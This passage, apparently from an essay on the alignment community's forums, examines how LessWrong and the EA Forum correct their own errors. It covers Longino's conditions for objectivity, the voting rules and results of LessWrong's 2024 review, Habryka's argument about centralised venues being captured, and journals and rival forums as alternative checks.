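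Researchers could measure this more directly by showing forum members the same unfamiliar argument under the name of either a respected LessWrong author or a mainstream academic. If members found many more faults in the argument when it carried the academic's name, exposure to outside work alone probably wouldn't be enough to protect accuracy.

### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, argues that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that people with different background assumptions can more easily notice what others take for granted. But criticism improves a community's knowledge only under four conditions, which the alignment forums meet to varying degrees.

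| Condition | What the forums have | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| **Venues:** recognised places for criticism | Comments, critical posts and LessWrong's annual review | Authors can ban critics from their own posts |
| **Uptake:** people respond to criticism and let it change their views | Long public replies to some critics | One regular EA Forum reader says powerful people almost never reply |
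| **Shared standards:** public criteria that both sides can appeal to | Published guidelines and reasons for moderators' decisions | Moderators also judge tone in ways they can't fully explain |
| **Tempered equality:** intellectual authority is shared equally among qualified people | Any admitted member can post | Votes from high-karma members count for much more |

The fourth condition is called "tempered" because it allows for differences in expertise. A forum can reasonably give an experienced researcher's view of an experiment more weight than a newcomer's. Karma is a poor measure of expertise, since people also earn it with popular essays on other subjects, and a leading expert who joins today starts with none.

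Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity as Longino defines it amounts to agreement about standards that depend on the community's circumstances. In Freedman's view, Longino's account gives a political reason to want diversity rather than a reason to expect more truth. Members of a forum could criticise one another fairly, by standards they all accept, and still agree on something false, so they also need experiments and forecasts that can prove them wrong.

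### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong's most systematic attempt to correct itself is its yearly review of old posts. In *Are we full of bullshit?*, the announcement of the review of posts from 2024, a member of the site's team explains that most questions on LessWrong can't be settled by quick, decisive experiments like those in physics, so members need to check whether posts that once excited them still make sense.

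Members first vote to nominate posts, then write reviews for a month, and then vote again. A post needs at least two positive votes to enter the discussion and at least one review to reach the final vote. Stronger votes use disproportionately more points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, and anyone who uses more than 500 points has all their votes scaled down. This discourages members from putting all their points behind a few favourites.

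*Voting results for the 2024 review* gives the totals:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts written in 2024 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 671 |
| Reviewed at least once, with a positive vote total | 196 |
| Chosen for display in the year's "Best of LessWrong" | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 94 |
| People who voted | 363 |
| People who cast six or more votes | 135 |

In LessWrong's review, the organisers multiplied each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, so a group that dominated the site's ordinary votes would start with an advantage. Moderators also keep some editorial discretion over the final list. The site planned to publish separate results for members with at least 1,000 karma and for everyone, which would show where established members disagree with the rest.

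The review protects critics by showing any critical review with at least 10 karma whenever LessWrong features the post. Ten karma is a low bar, so a critic doesn't need majority support. One post about AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, appears with a prominent objection. The organisers also thanked Zack Davis, the critic of LessWrong's moderation, for being the reviewer whom voters disagreed with most. The results post reports that at least one of his reviews influenced its author's vote.

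Members have found two weaknesses in the review. One commenter pointed out that it looks for the best posts, while a test for nonsense should look for popular posts that turned out to be false. A member replied that anyone can compare a post's original karma with its result in the review. But more than 4,100 posts weren't nominated, and a reader can't tell which ones members rejected and which they forgot.

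The other problem is that a critical review can help a bad post by qualifying it for the final vote when nobody else has reviewed it. One user suggested that critical reviews shouldn't count towards qualification. In *Deeper reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 review*, the organisers extended the discussion period, partly to get more detailed criticism of the leading posts.

Even a good correction may reach few people. Zollman's 2025 overview describes a model in which a correction spreads only among people who have heard the original claim, so it never reaches as many people as the claim. In its announcement, LessWrong is similarly pessimistic about getting corrections to everyone who needs them.

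There seems to be no published evidence on how often the review catches errors. LessWrong could collect posts whose main claims turned out to be wrong and check whether they did worse in the review than equally popular posts whose claims turned out to be right. It could also ask outside specialists to review a random sample of popular posts. Raemon wrote in an earlier announcement that members could nominate papers and blog posts from other sites. This helps include work that the review would otherwise omit, but LessWrong's members still choose and judge it.

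The EA Forum has also held a review, *Effective altruism the first decade forum review*, which covered all posts from before 2021. Only people who had an account before December 2021 could take part, which kept out sockpuppets created for the vote.

### One venue or many

Habryka argued in *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* that people who unite others behind a good cause should first ask whether they can keep control of what they build. In one of his parables, a wise king unites many small kingdoms. A rival then poisons him and rules all the kingdoms in his name. If the kingdoms had stayed separate, the rival would have gained only one.

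Habryka suggested that the world might be better off if several existing fields studied AI on their own terms, even if they reasoned less well, because they would be harder to hijack. He suggested this because he thinks the frontier labs already influence the AI safety field's outlook. He also worries that AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalist community have no plan for defending what they have built. They attract money and talent, but they coordinate through prestige and what he calls "the vibes", which nobody can reliably steer. He doesn't oppose all concentration of power, and he praises the founders of the United States for making such a plan.

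He applied the same doubt to LessWrong. The site has no formal membership, and he thought it would be "more surprising than not" if its culture in ten years were still roughly what he wanted. He could think of hardly any online communities that had kept to their founders' aims. One commenter offered Wikipedia as an example, but another thought it had drifted from those aims about ten years earlier.

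Someone else objected that scattered groups are usually easier to co-opt. The Spanish conquerors in the Americas exploited rivalries among local peoples, and the Persian empire paid Greek cities to fight one another. Habryka answered that the present movement has the worst of both arrangements, with plenty of resources but little organisation. He thought it could become safer by splitting up or adopting formal membership and something like courts. Another commenter proposed a less demanding safeguard, a norm that anyone in an important leadership role must debate representatives of the main opposing views.

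Both sides have a point, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one large forum has a 10 percent chance of being captured over ten years, and small forums are easier to capture.

| Arrangement | At least one forum captured | All forums captured |
|---|---|---|
| One large forum, 10% risk | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent forums, 10% risk each | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five small independent forums, 30% risk each | 83% | 0.2% |
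| The same five, plus an 8% chance that one event captures them all | 85% | 8% |

*Invented numbers.*

Having more forums makes it more likely that someone will capture at least one, as Habryka's critic would expect. It also makes the capture of every forum much less likely, but only if the forums are independent. A shared funder, owner or group of leading figures removes most of the benefit. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a team and a database, so for this purpose they are nearly one site. The EA Forum has a different owner and moderators, but many of its users and funders belong to the same community.

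Other commenters were less worried about LessWrong's future. One thought the most likely bad outcome was that the site would become dull, which would do little harm. Another argued that the site depends on Habryka but may not need a succession plan if very powerful AI arrives soon. Skipping a plan for that reason is risky because AI might take longer than expected, and even if it doesn't, members will most need a reliable forum in the years just before it arrives.

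### Journals, conferences and rival forums

Habryka mentioned journals among the institutions that might help the field change its views more deliberately. Their main advantage is that an editor can ask a specialist to examine a paper that hardly anyone has upvoted. LessWrong's moderators also can't stop a journal from publishing a critic. But for now the new Alignment Journal will check few of the strategic arguments that a faction would most want to control.

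Journals have problems of their own. In another of Habryka's parables, a scientist founds a promising field, and careerists then fill it with flashy papers on easier problems. Authors can also mislead readers by not publishing unfavourable results, as a propagandist does in one version of Weatherall and colleagues' model. If all of a journal's reviewers are regular LessWrong users, they may share the assumptions that most need checking.

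Academic conferences are better at bringing in people who don't read the forums. A machine-learning researcher with no interest in LessWrong's debates can still notice that an experiment lacks a control condition. Conferences are slower than forums, though, and suit experiments better than arguments about strategy.

A rival forum can publish strategic arguments within hours and give people a place to criticise LessWrong's moderators. Its main weakness is readership, since the communities that left Reddit lost many of their members and newcomers. If all the critics move to the rival, the original site can also become more one-sided. According to a commenter under Habryka's post, pro-Russian editors who failed to take over Russian Wikipedia left for copies such as Runiversalis. Their departure probably protected Russian Wikipedia, but a forum that lost its honest critics this way would be worse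 off.

Separate sites work best as a check when people read more than one of them. LessWrong already shows critical reviews beside featured posts. It could also show serious replies published elsewhere, especially when the post's author has banned the critic from commenting.
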